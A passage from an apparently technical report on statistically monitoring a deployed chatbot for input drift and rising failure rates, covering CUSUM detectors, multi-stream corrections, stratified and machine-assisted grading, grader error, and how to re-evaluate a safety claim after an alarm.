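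The formula overestimates the delay here. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) proves that ln(ARL) can exceed the delay times the divergence by at most a constant, which depends on P and Q and is large for a small change in a rare group. A threshold of 16.1 guarantees an average of at least 10 million prompts between false alarms, but the true average in this example would be about 4 billion. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) notes that a developer can find a more exact threshold by simulation. Doing so here would cut the delay to roughly 2,400 prompts. The figures below keep the guaranteed threshold because real traffic rarely meets a simulation's assumptions.

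### Monitoring inputs or monitoring failures

The developer could instead grade responses and watch for a rise in failures. Change 1 raises the failure rate from 0.0000628 to 0.000113, and each graded response provides only about 0.000016 units of evidence. At the same run length, detection takes about 1 million graded responses, roughly 245 times as many observations as monitoring inputs takes.

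Suppose the product receives 10 million prompts a day and the developer classifies or grades 1% of them, or 100,000. The input monitor then detects change 1 in about an hour, after 410,000 prompts have arrived. The failure rate is higher by 0.00005, so about 20 extra failures get through. The failure monitor takes ten days and lets through about 5,000. (Simulated thresholds would shorten both delays, to about 2,400 and 250,000 observations, and leave a hundredfold gap.)

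The comparison favours the input monitor because the developer has already identified the dangerous group and can label it accurately. With the imperfect labelling model described earlier, each prompt provides about half as much evidence, so the delay and the extra failures both double. The comparison also covers only input drift, not behaviour change.

Smaller changes can do more damage before the alarm. The table assumes a CUSUM designed for each change.

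| Group C's share rises from 1% to | Classified prompts before the alarm | Extra failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 620 | 9 |
| 2% | 4,100 | 20 |
| 1.5% | 14,700 | 37 |
| 1.1% | 330,000 | 160 |

A change half as large causes half as many failures per day but takes about four times as long to detect, so the total number of failures before detection roughly doubles. The rise to 1.1% is still not an emergency, because it brings the failure rate to only 0.000068, well below the bound of 0.0001.

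Classifying more prompts reduces the harm almost in proportion. If the developer classified 10% of traffic and kept false alarms 100 days apart, about two extra failures would get through instead of 20. The sampling rate can also vary. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that skips observations while there is little sign of a change. On normally distributed data, it used less than half the observations, and its delay was within 10% of the full procedure's.

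### Monitoring many groups at once

If a developer monitors 500 topic shares, each with its own CUSUM set for one false alarm per 10 million prompts, the monitors together could raise a false alarm every 20,000 prompts, or five a day at 100,000 prompts a day. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that multiplying each monitor's required run length by the number of monitors restores the overall guarantee. The monitors need not be independent, which matters because one topic's share can grow only if others shrink. However, each monitor must remain valid when the decision to stop can depend on all of them.

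The correction adds ln(500), or 6.2, to the threshold. Detecting change 1 then takes about 5,700 prompts instead of 4,100, which is a small added delay for monitoring 499 other topics.

The developer can also divide the false-alarm budget unequally. Halme and Koivunen describe thresholds that depend on the weight given to each possible change, where the weights add up to 1. If group C gets half the weight, its threshold rises by only ln(2), and the delay is about 4,300 prompts. The delay for a similar change in any of the other 499 groups is about 5,900 prompts.

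Searching for every possible combination of changes requires much more evidence. If the sizes of the changes in all K streams are unknown, the evidence required grows by about (K/2) · ln(ln(ARL)), according to a bound that Halme and Koivunen cite. For K = 500, that is about 700 units, compared with 6.2 for a list of 500 separate changes. This figure is only a rough guide because the bound is for very long run lengths and a fixed K. Pooling evidence helps when a change affects many streams, but *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) finds that Lorden's classical formula gives the delay when very few streams change.

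No monitor with a finite run length can guarantee that at most 5% of alarms are false for every way of choosing when to report. Even if nothing changes, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and a developer who reports at that moment reports only false discoveries. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For a 5% limit over a period of at most 9 million prompts (about 90 days), the developer would set the required run length to 9 million divided by 0.05, or 180 million. With 500 groups, detecting change 1 by itself would then take about 6,400 prompts.

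### Choosing the threshold by cost

To choose a run length, a team needs rough values for four quantities:

- N, the number of prompts it classifies in a year (36.5 million here)
- R, the cost of a needless re-evaluation
- c, the number of harmful changes it expects in a year
- F, the cost it assigns to one extra failure

Each unit added to ln(ARL) lets through g more failures before the alarm. For the input monitor and change 1, g is about 1.3. The yearly cost is then

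N · R / ARL + c · F · g · ln(ARL)

and it is lowest when ARL = N · R / (c · F · g). Halme and Koivunen describe a similar loss function from Shiryaev's work in the 1960s, which adds the probability of a false alarm to a multiple of the expected delay.

| Average run length | False alarms a year, at most | Extra failures, monitoring inputs | Extra failures, monitoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37 | 18 | 4,300 |
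| 10 million | 3.7 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 0.37 | 23 | 5,700 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 26 | 6,500 |

If a needless re-evaluation costs $20,000, the team values each extra failure at $1,000, and it expects one change like change 1 a year, the best run length for the input monitor is about 570 million prompts, or one false alarm in 16 years. Increasing the run length from 10 million to 570 million prompts avoids more than three false alarms a year but lets through about five more failures. For the failure monitor, g is about 310. Its best run length is only 2.3 million responses, or about 16 false alarms a year, because detection is so slow that any reduction in delay is valuable.

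The team doesn't need precise costs, because a tenfold error in its estimate of the ratio between R and F changes the input monitor's delay by 590 prompts and about three failures. But the cost of a false alarm should include its effect on staff. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alarms or turn them off.

A calculated run length of 16 years assumes that prompts are independent and the reference is accurate. In practice, most false alarms will probably occur because these assumptions fail.

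### Heavy users and scripts

With a threshold of 16.1, the alarm goes off if 24 prompts from group C enter the sample in quick succession. A script that sends 3,000 questions about medication in a minute would usually set it off by itself, since about 30 of them would be in the 1% sample.

A few clients can send most of a model's traffic. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed billions of requests to models on Alibaba's cloud service. For one model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A few large clients caused most of the bursts and shifts in the traffic, while most clients behaved predictably.

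This problem shows up as an alarm that disappears when the developer removes one account's prompts. To fix it, the developer can sample by user, as for the embedding tests, for example by taking at most one prompt per account per day.

If one pharmacy's chatbot really does double group C's share of prompts, the failure rate rises, but a monitor that samples by user would barely detect the increase. A developer should therefore monitor the largest clients separately, which is practical when 29 of them account for most of the traffic.

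### Daily and weekly cycles

Xiang and colleagues found that request volume peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Average input length also varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that daily and weekly cycles persisted throughout a year in which the mix of models and interfaces changed. *FineServe* (2026), however, which covers 1.48 billion requests to a global platform, found no pronounced daily pattern in volume. These findings don't show how topics vary, so a developer has to check that directly.

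Suppose group C makes up 1.5% of prompts for six hours every night and about 0.83% for the rest of the day, so its average is still 1%. If a quarter of the daily sample arrives during those six hours, S gains about 10 each night on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and would cross the threshold on more than half of nights. Alarms that recur at the same hour or on the same weekday are an obvious sign of such a cycle.

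The developer can correct for this by comparing each period with matching earlier ones, such as Sunday night with earlier Sunday nights. The CUSUM then uses the share expected at that hour instead of the fixed 1%. Xie and colleagues describe a general version in which the likelihood ratio at each step depends on past observations. Under certain conditions, the delay formula still holds if the long-run average evidence per observation replaces the divergence.

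The release test is too small to provide the matching periods. Its 30,000 prompts, spread over the 168 hours of a week, come to about 179 per hour, and fewer than two of those are from group C. One solution is to estimate the shape of the cycle from several weeks of live traffic but take the overall level from the release test, so that the comparison still includes any drift before launch.

### Errors in the reference sample

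Mei warns that monitors are very sensitive to errors in the estimated starting distribution. If group C's true share is 0.12 percentage points (two standard errors) above the estimate from the 30,000 test prompts, the CUSUM in the example raises false alarms about fifty times as often. The alarms tend to start soon after launch, involve the same group every time, and return whenever the developer restarts the monitor.

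A larger reference sample helps, as does the upper confidence limit suggested for e-detectors. The developer should also calibrate the threshold on past traffic. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which describes a monitor for predicted probabilities, notes that an unstable data stream can increase the long-run false-alarm rate. It recommends setting the alarm level by how many false alarms the user can tolerate rather than by convention.

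The small-sample problem with the population stability index also appears in daily monitoring. Singh's simulations covered 30 days without drift, using census data with 14 features and the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 observations a day, the index raised a false alarm every day. With 200 a day, it raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days, and with 300 a day, it raised none.

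For prompts, the developer can replay randomly chosen past weeks through the monitor, keeping each week intact to preserve its cycles and bursts. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so the developer can estimate a long average run length from short replays. If 5% of the replayed weeks set off the alarm, the average run length is about 7/−ln(0.95), or 136 days. If too many weeks set it off, the developer raises the threshold and repeats the replay. The past weeks must not contain harmful drift, or the threshold will be set too high to detect it.

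### Trivial drift in heavy traffic

Like the two-sample tests, a sequential monitor with enough data will detect changes that nobody needs to act on. In the running example, a CUSUM designed for a rise from 1% to 1.05% would detect it in about 13 days, although the failure rate would be only 4% higher. Frequent alarms followed by unchanged re-test results suggest that the monitor is detecting such changes.

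The solution is to test against a tolerance, as the e-detector does with its range of acceptable traffic. A CUSUM can do this by using the highest acceptable value as its baseline. Mei notes that, among rules that detect a given harmful value equally fast, this one runs longest before a false alarm in the worst acceptable case.

The alarm rule derived from the headroom allows group C's share to grow by 0.8 percentage points, to 1.8%. But a monitor that accepts any share up to 1.8% is slow to detect a rise to 2%.

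| Highest acceptable share | Classified prompts to detect a rise to 2% | Extra failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,100 | 20 |
| 1.5% | 21,000 | 105 |
| 1.8% | 148,000 | 740 |

It therefore makes sense to set the monitor's limit below the level at which the bound may no longer hold. With a limit of 1.5%, the monitor allows for ordinary variation and still detects change 1 in about five hours.

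*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a test of a monitor with this kind of allowance, which tracked errors instead of inputs. In a replay of multiple-choice questions answered by a small Qwen model, the alarm went off within 5,000 queries for every shift that an independent audit had classed as harmful, and for no benign shift. In a related comparison, the monitor did as well as CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors that were given the true error rate after the change, except when that rate was close to the allowance.

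### Temporary and gradual drift

The delay formula assumes that traffic changes suddenly and stays changed. If a news story doubles group C's share for half an hour, the monitor classifies only about 2,100 prompts in that time and will often miss the surge. One such surge causes only about ten extra failures, but failures from repeated surges could add up without setting off an alarm.

Gradual drift is harder to judge because there is no single moment from which to measure the delay. In the earlier example, group C's share rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 20 weeks. The CUSUM designed for a sudden doubling will usually raise an alarm in about the sixth week, when the share is near 1.3%. Chance variation sets it off, since the share is still below the 1.44% at which S tends to climb. By then there have been about 2,600 extra failures, compared with 20 for the sudden change. But the failure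 rate is only about 0.000076, and it does not reach the bound of 0.0001 until the fifteenth week. For gradual drift, the failure rate at the time of the alarm is therefore a more useful measure than the delay.

Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for changes that pass through several stages of unknown length. A simpler method is to run several CUSUMs side by side, designed for rises to 1.2%, 1.5%, 2% and 4%. Using four monitors adds ln(4), about 1.4, to the threshold, which delays detection of a sudden doubling by about 350 prompts. The monitor designed for 1.2% starts to climb when the share passes 1.1%, so it gives earlier warning of slow growth. It will also raise alarms for changes well within the tolerance, so a developer might respond to its alarms by grading more responses from group C and save a full re-test for alarms from the other monitors.

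## Checking the failure rate on graded responses

A monitor that counts prompts can detect a doubling of group C (medication and self-harm) within about an hour. But the failure rate can rise with no visible change in the prompts, or stay the same while they change a great deal, so the developer has to grade some current responses to learn how often the system fails now.

### What a prompt monitor misses

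Suppose a model update doubles group C's failure rate from 0.5% to 1% while traffic stays the same. The overall failure rate rises to 0.000113, as it does after change 1, but every measure of input drift stays at its usual level because only the model's behaviour has changed.

A developer that rents a model may not know when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may change the hardware, software or model behind an endpoint without changing its version number. It sends a one-token prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens over time, which is enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Many endpoints don't return these probabilities, but *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) needs only ordinary access. It sends a fixed set of prompts repeatedly and adds up the evidence of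 change with e-values, the betting scores used in e-detectors.

Such tests check for any change, however small. For example, the null hypothesis in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is that the model's parameters are identical. Most small updates are harmless, so a positive result is only a reason to rerun the release test on its original prompts. Because the prompts are the same, any rise in failures beyond chance comes from a change in the system.

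Some harmful prompts are too rare to noticeably change any category's share. If one prompt in 20,000 contains a jailbreak that always works, it adds 0.00005 to the failure rate, as much as change 1 does. A daily sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about five of these, possibly spread over several categories.

Wording can also affect the failure rate within a category. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 25 non-adversarial rewrites of each of 309 harmful questions. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million for the original and 19% for the worst rewrite. The 19% figure is the highest of 25 estimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites produced harmful answers sooner. Both versions would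 get the same topic label, and their embeddings would probably be close.

### Testing for harm instead of change

Prompt monitors also raise alarms that nobody needs, as most distance measures do after change 2, the benign move from everyday writing to coding.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) set out the first clear alternative in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, whatever its form, so a monitor should track the model's errors. They criticise the conformal martingales of Vovk and colleagues for reacting to any departure from the old distribution.

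Their test compares two hypotheses, where ε is the rise in the failure rate that the developer will tolerate:

- H₀: r_Q ≤ r_P + ε (the drift is benign)
- H₁: r_Q > r_P + ε (the drift is harmful)

It works as follows:

1. Before release, calculate an upper limit U on r_P that is wrong with probability at most δ₁.
2. After each graded response, or each batch, calculate a lower limit L on r_Q from all the grades so far. The probability that L is ever too high, at any point in the monitoring, must be at most δ₂.
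3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. If the drift is benign and both limits are correct, L ≤ r_Q ≤ r_P + ε ≤ U + ε, so there is no alarm. An ordinary 95% limit would not work in step 2, because checking it repeatedly would eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are somewhat wider but hold at all times simultaneously.

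The test assumes nothing about how the inputs changed, only that errors have a maximum size, as they do when each grade is 0 or 1. It responds to behaviour change as well as input drift. For a relative tolerance, the alarm rule becomes L > (1 + ε)U. The developer can also compare L with a fixed limit, such as the highest acceptable failure rate, T. To control the average run length instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the developer can start a new copy of the test at every step.

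The drawback of this check is that someone has to supply the correct answers or, for a language model, grade the responses. The answers or grades can arrive late, and they don't have to cover every response.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, tolerating an increase in the error rate of up to ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although a person would arguably find it the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently pushed the error rate past the tolerance. Both results support measuring errors directly, because how different the inputs looked was a poor guide to how much the error rate rose. However, the tolerances were five to ten percentage points, and the models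 were small image classifiers.

### Current failures and cheaper grades

When the distribution keeps drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average failure rate since monitoring began. That average can hide a late change. If change 1 happens after a year at the release rate of 0.0000628, the average since launch takes almost three more years to exceed 0.0001.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current rate instead. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most T at every step. With z equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, each grade multiplies the wealth by

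1 + λ(z − T)

where the bettor chooses λ from earlier grades only. As with conformal martingales, an alarm at 1/δ is false with probability at most δ, but losses during a long quiet period can delay detection. The method still needs a grade for each response it uses.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human grades by adding machine grades. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

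(average machine grade on responses that no human has graded) + (average of human grade minus machine grade on the rest)

The second term corrects the machine grader's bias, so the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the grader is. A better grader only makes the estimate less noisy.

The experiment used a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with one human label and 15 machine labels per step. From step 200, the inputs included questions that a larger model had got wrong, and the true error rate passed the limit at step 280. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raised an alarm at about step 530. The new method raised one at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the machine grader. These improvements are modest, and errors were common in this experiment. For a failure rate near 1 in 10,000, nearly all the human grades would be zeros, and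 the correction would depend on a handful of disagreements between human and machine grades.

### Estimating failures without grades

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to run Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with no grades after release. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. Using labelled data from before release, they choose a cut-off above which a predicted error usually means a real one. After release, they estimate the share of real errors by tracking the share of inputs above the cut-off and subtracting the share that was above it by mistake before release.

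In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, this method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Replacing true errors with predicted ones detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. For these figures, a shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm with the true errors. On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

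The guarantee depends on the assumption that the share of inputs flagged by mistake does not grow after release. Zhang and colleagues object that assumptions behind label-free methods are hard to check. In their image experiment, a different label-free method never raised an alarm.

For rare failures, the assumption is hard to check and can also be badly wrong. Suppose the second model flags exactly the prompts in group C. Since 99.5% of those prompts don't lead to a failure, nearly every flag is a mistake, and the number of mistakes doubles when group C doubles. The method would subtract the old mistake rate of 0.995% from the new flag rate of 2% and estimate that about 1% of all responses fail, which is a hundred times the true rate. It would give the same estimate if all the growth came from harmless questions about vitamins. The method also cannot detect behaviour change, because the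 second model receives only the input. It is a prompt monitor that has learned which prompts are risky, and a developer should treat its alarms as those of a prompt monitor.

### How many grades a rare failure takes

Direct grading makes no such assumption, but it needs a very large sample. Suppose the developer grades randomly chosen responses after change 1, allows no rise above the bound of 0.0001, and checks the result once. The lower 95% limit is roughly the measured rate minus 1.645 standard errors. For an even chance that it exceeds 0.0001 when the true rate, r, is 0.0001127, the sample must be about

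n = 1.645² · r / (r − 0.0001)² ≈ 1.9 million

In that many responses, the developer expects 213 failures where the bound allows 189. At 100,000 grades a day, this takes 19 days.

Continuous monitoring takes longer. Even a bettor who knew the new failure rate and started betting at the moment of the change would need about 3.9 million grades on average to reach a wealth of 20, the alarm level for a 5% chance of a false alarm. (The failure monitor described earlier needed only about a million because it tested against the exact release rate, which a real developer doesn't know.)

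### Grading more responses from risky groups

Most of those grades go to everyday writing and coding, where failures are very rare. The remedy is stratified grading, in which the developer samples each group separately, estimates its failure rate, and weights the estimates by current shares:

estimated r_Q = Σ Q_g · (failures in group g) / (grades in group g)

The shares come from the prompt monitor.

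Suppose the developer grades 10,000 responses from group C after change 1 and finds 50 failures. The group's estimated failure rate is 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0007. The group's current share is 2%, so it contributes an estimated 0.0001 to the overall failure rate, with a standard error of 0.000014. A random sample would need about 500,000 responses to include as many from group C.

At release, when the group's share was 1%, the same failure rate within the group would have contributed 0.00005 to the overall failure rate. Assuming the other groups are no safer than before, the 10,000 grades therefore show clearly that the drift has added about 0.00005 to the overall rate.

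They do not prove that the overall rate is above 0.0001, because group C contributes exactly that much and the excess comes from the other two groups. Proving it takes the fewest grades when the number in each group is proportional to the group's share times the standard deviation of its grades, √(r_g(1 − r_g)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts it to tests of language models. In the example, this means about 180,000 grades from everyday writing, 106,000 from coding and 116,000 from group C. The total of about 400,000 is less than a quarter of the random sample, but still large.

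A developer who has made a safety claim should not wait for this proof. With 50 failures in 10,000, the upper limit on group C's failure rate is again about 0.0063, and 2% of that is 0.000126, already above the bound. The data therefore no longer support the claim, even though nobody has shown it to be false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule requires proof before raising an alarm, which makes sense when an alarm means retraining a model. For a failure-rate bound, it makes more sense to raise an alarm once the claim loses its support, as the alarm rule based on headroom does.

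Stratified grading also works well for detecting behaviour change in a known risky group. If an update doubles group C's failure rate to 1%, a CUSUM on that group's grades, with the same threshold of 16.1 as before, needs about 8,300 grades to raise an alarm, compared with about a million when responses are sampled at random. At 1,000 group C grades a day, the alarm comes after eight or nine days, by which time the update has caused about 4,000 extra failures.

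The other groups still need some grades, because a jailbreak may look like a request for a short story. A developer who followed Neyman allocation literally would stop grading any group with no observed failures, because its estimated standard deviation is zero. A minimum of 1,000 grades a day from everyday writing would give 30,000 in a month. If none of those responses failed, the upper limit on that group's failure rate would be 0.0001.

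Within a group, the developer can grade the most suspicious responses more often and weight each one less, in proportion to how much more likely it was to be sampled. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this with stratification, which protects against a badly calibrated risk score. A failure that the score rated as safe is dangerous because that one case can carry a very large weight.

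Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to the responses to one prompt. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights. They tested it on short sets of single-message prompts and have not yet estimated rates on realistic user prompts.

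*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment with models that write code, using 1,024 graded outputs for each batch. With the same number of grades, ordinary sampling found no failures in most of the models. But when the amplified failures included few of the kinds the real model produced, ALE's estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear.

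### Errors in the grades

At these rates, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the failures. If it flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of acceptable responses, then

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · r

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses. At release it flags 0.00106 of all responses, about 17 times the true failure rate. After change 1 it flags 0.00110, an increase of only 4%, even though the failure rate has risen by 80%.

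*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this formula to correct the alarm threshold, estimating both error rates from a small set of responses with known grades. For a failure-rate bound of 0.0001, the threshold here would be 0.00109. But the developer has to know FPR very accurately. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.00001, a tenth of the bound, takes about 10 million human grades.

Grader error can also make benign drift look harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of everyday writing and 0.2% of coding, change 2 raises the share of flagged responses by 0.03 percentage points, which is six times the real increase in failures after change 1.

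Stratified grading eases both problems. If 10,000 responses from group C include 50 real failures, this grader flags about 45 of those failures, along with 10 good responses. A person can read all 55 and remove the false flags.

The five missed failures are harder to find because they are among more than 9,900 unflagged responses. The developer can estimate the miss rate by running the grader on known failures. If the grader catches 90% of 200 known failures, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The known failures must come from a source other than the grader's own flags, or the estimated miss rate will be zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human grades with a large set of machine grades and uses bounds on the grader's error rates, which helps when there are too few human grades to estimate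 those rates precisely.

Human review can also be stratified. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that this saves the most when the machine grader agrees well with people on some kinds of judgement and badly on others, especially if the first group is larger. For a chatbot, that would probably mean little human review of coding answers and much more of conversations about self-harm.

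### A monitor that missed most of a shift

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a discouraging result for monitoring with labels. The paper studies certificates for classifiers that may decline to answer. A certificate states, with a set confidence, that at least a given share of the answers, usually 90%, is correct. In one experiment, the monitor detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 "probes".

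The experiment used five classifiers that sort user requests by intent, with 30 repetitions each. To simulate behaviour change, the researchers turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged. The monitor checked two signals at 40 checkpoints and obtained labels for 5% of traffic. The 11.3% is presumably the share of repetitions in which the monitor raised an alarm.

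The paper does not define a probe. If a probe is a request, the monitor had only about 100 labels, with two or three extra errors among them. If a probe is a labelled request, the monitor had 2,000 labels with up to 50 extra errors, which should have been much easier to detect, so the first reading fits the result better. The monitor also used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm allowance among the tests, as in the corrected weekly test. With two signals and 40 checkpoints, each test would get one-eightieth of the allowance, so a sequential test would probably have done better.

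The result is therefore mainly a warning about small labelling budgets, but it is still sobering because the simulated shift was about 500 times the rise in the failure rate after change 1.

Priye and colleagues also tried to restore certificates after a shift. When irrelevant requests grew to 30% of traffic, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the exact likelihood ratios raised it to 93.5%, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting cannot correct for a change in behaviour, because the inputs are the same and every ratio is 1. After a 5% shift of that kind, with new labels, the classifier answered about half of all requests, and 91.3% of its answers were correct. After a 10% shift, none of the repeated runs produced a certificate, even with new labels.

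## Re-evaluating after an alarm

An alarm shows only that the monitored data have changed. The cause may be a software fault, a harmless shift in traffic or a real rise in risk, and the developer should find out which before running new tests.

### Ruling out faults

To check the monitoring software, the developer can keep a few thousand reference prompts with their original embeddings and labels, and process them again after an alarm. The new embeddings should match the saved ones apart from rounding, and nearly all the labels should be the same. If the differences are larger than this, the embedding model, the labelling model or a preprocessing step has probably changed.

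This check won't reveal a fault in the logs. If a mobile app stops sending its logs, for instance, its users drop out of the sample, and the topics they favour make up a smaller share of it. Comparing the number of prompts logged with the number served, by app and region, will usually reveal the missing logs. The developer should also remove duplicates and recalculate each topic's share without the largest accounts.

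For a CUSUM, a reasonable estimate of when the change began is the last time the total S was zero. In the earlier example, this was after batch 4, just before the share of group C (medication and self-harm) doubled. If the date matches a software release, that release is the first thing to investigate.

### Finding out what changed

If the alarm came from graded responses, either the inputs or the model's behaviour may have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that ordinary two-sample tests cannot directly test for a change in outcomes on the same inputs. *WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors side by side. One tracks how badly a model's predictions fit the outcomes and adapts to mild changes in the inputs, and the other tracks the inputs alone. *WATCH* diagnoses an extreme change in the inputs if both monitors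 raise an alarm, and a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if only the first does.

The second diagnosis assumes that the input monitor misses nothing. A monitor based on embeddings could easily miss a doubling of group C, and the developer would then wrongly blame the model. *What Changed?* (2026) instead measures how much of each drift comes from the inputs and how much from the relationship, although it reports that *WATCH* is much faster when the drift is strong.

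A simpler option for a chatbot developer is to run old test prompts through the current system. It is best to start with a risky group, where a change in the failure rate is easier to detect. In the running example, 50 of the 10,000 extra prompts from group C led to failures. If an update had doubled the group's failure rate, rerunning those prompts would produce about 100 failures, far more than chance would explain. The same update would raise the expected number of failures on the 30,000 release prompts only from about two to about three.

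If the inputs have changed, the developer estimates each group's new share. The prompts that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the change, because the monitor is most likely to go off when random variation makes the change look larger than it is. Prompts that arrive after the alarm give a less biased estimate. The developer should also check whether the mix of prompts has changed within any group that grew, by splitting the group into subgroups and reading some of its prompts.

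### Deciding whether the claim still holds

Suppose the developer publicly claims a failure rate of at most 0.00015. Under the alarm rule described earlier, the risk-weighted change in shares must then stay within the headroom of 0.00005.

Change 2, the move to coding, comes to 0.00003, so the claim stands and no new tests are necessary.

Change 1, the doubling of group C, comes to 0.000063, so the developer can no longer support the bound of 0.00015, only a higher one of 0.000163. The higher bound combines two 95% limits, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. Alternatively, the developer can apply Bishop and Povyakalo's rule to the release test alone, which gives a bound of 0.0002 at 95% confidence.

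If the release test did not cover the growing group, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is 1, and the group uses up the headroom once it reaches 0.005% of traffic. The developer should then suspend the claim until there are new tests. The developer also has to suspend the claim if the model's behaviour changes, because every limit in the calculation describes the old behaviour.

### What to claim in the meantime

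Suppose a new group, D, now makes up 0.5% of traffic, and the other groups have shrunk in proportion. If every prompt in D could fail, the bound on all current traffic is about 0.0051, or 1 in 200, which is valid but not very useful.

A narrower claim is more informative. The developer can say that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 for the 99.5% of prompts that fall in the tested groups, and that nobody has yet tested the remaining 0.5%. Continuing to publish the old figure without this exception would be misleading, even with the test date attached.

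The developer can also restrict what the system does. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly grades a random sample of recent outputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. Whenever the limit exceeds the tolerance, the system declines to answer or hands over to a person, and escalates to stronger measures such as retraining or restoring an earlier version. This rule treats the system as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, which suits a safety claim. In experiments, mostly on image classification, it led to almost no periods of unsafe operation, with moderate overhead.

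Their certificate needs few labels because the error rates it checks are fairly high. For a tolerance of 0.0001, it would need at least 30,000 clean grades from the recent window. A chatbot developer would do better to restrict group D alone, for example by sending that group's prompts to a more cautious model. If a filter catches 90% of those prompts and the cautious model never fails, the prompts the filter misses, which make up 0.05% of traffic, could still add 0.0005 to the failure rate. The interim bound would then be about 0.0006.

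### Reweighting the old results

The quickest way to get a new bound is to weight each old test result by its group's current share divided by the group's old share. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies this method to score models for a particular mix of uses. The method assumes that the old test covered every kind of prompt in the new mix and that the model performs as before on each kind.

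Uneven weights make the old sample less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each result. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) credits it to Kish, who introduced it in 1965. If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the actual number of results. If 99 results have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the ESS is only 3.9, because that one result makes up half of the total weight.

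Suppose group C grows from 1% to 20% of traffic. Each of its 300 test results gets a weight of 20, and every other result gets a weight of about 0.81. The effective sample size falls from 30,000 to about 6,500.

Even the effective sample size is too optimistic for rare failures. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula for it is only a loose approximation of how many new samples would estimate the quantity of interest equally well. That number depends on the quantity, but the formula uses only the weights. In one of the paper's examples, all the weights are equal, so the formula gives no loss, yet the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

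In the running example, most failures come from group C, whose results have the largest weights. The table compares the formula's result with the number of new responses, calculated from the true rates, that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

| Group C's share rises from 1% to | ESS by the formula | Equivalent number of new responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29,700 | 15,900 |
| 20% | 6,500 | 1,500 |

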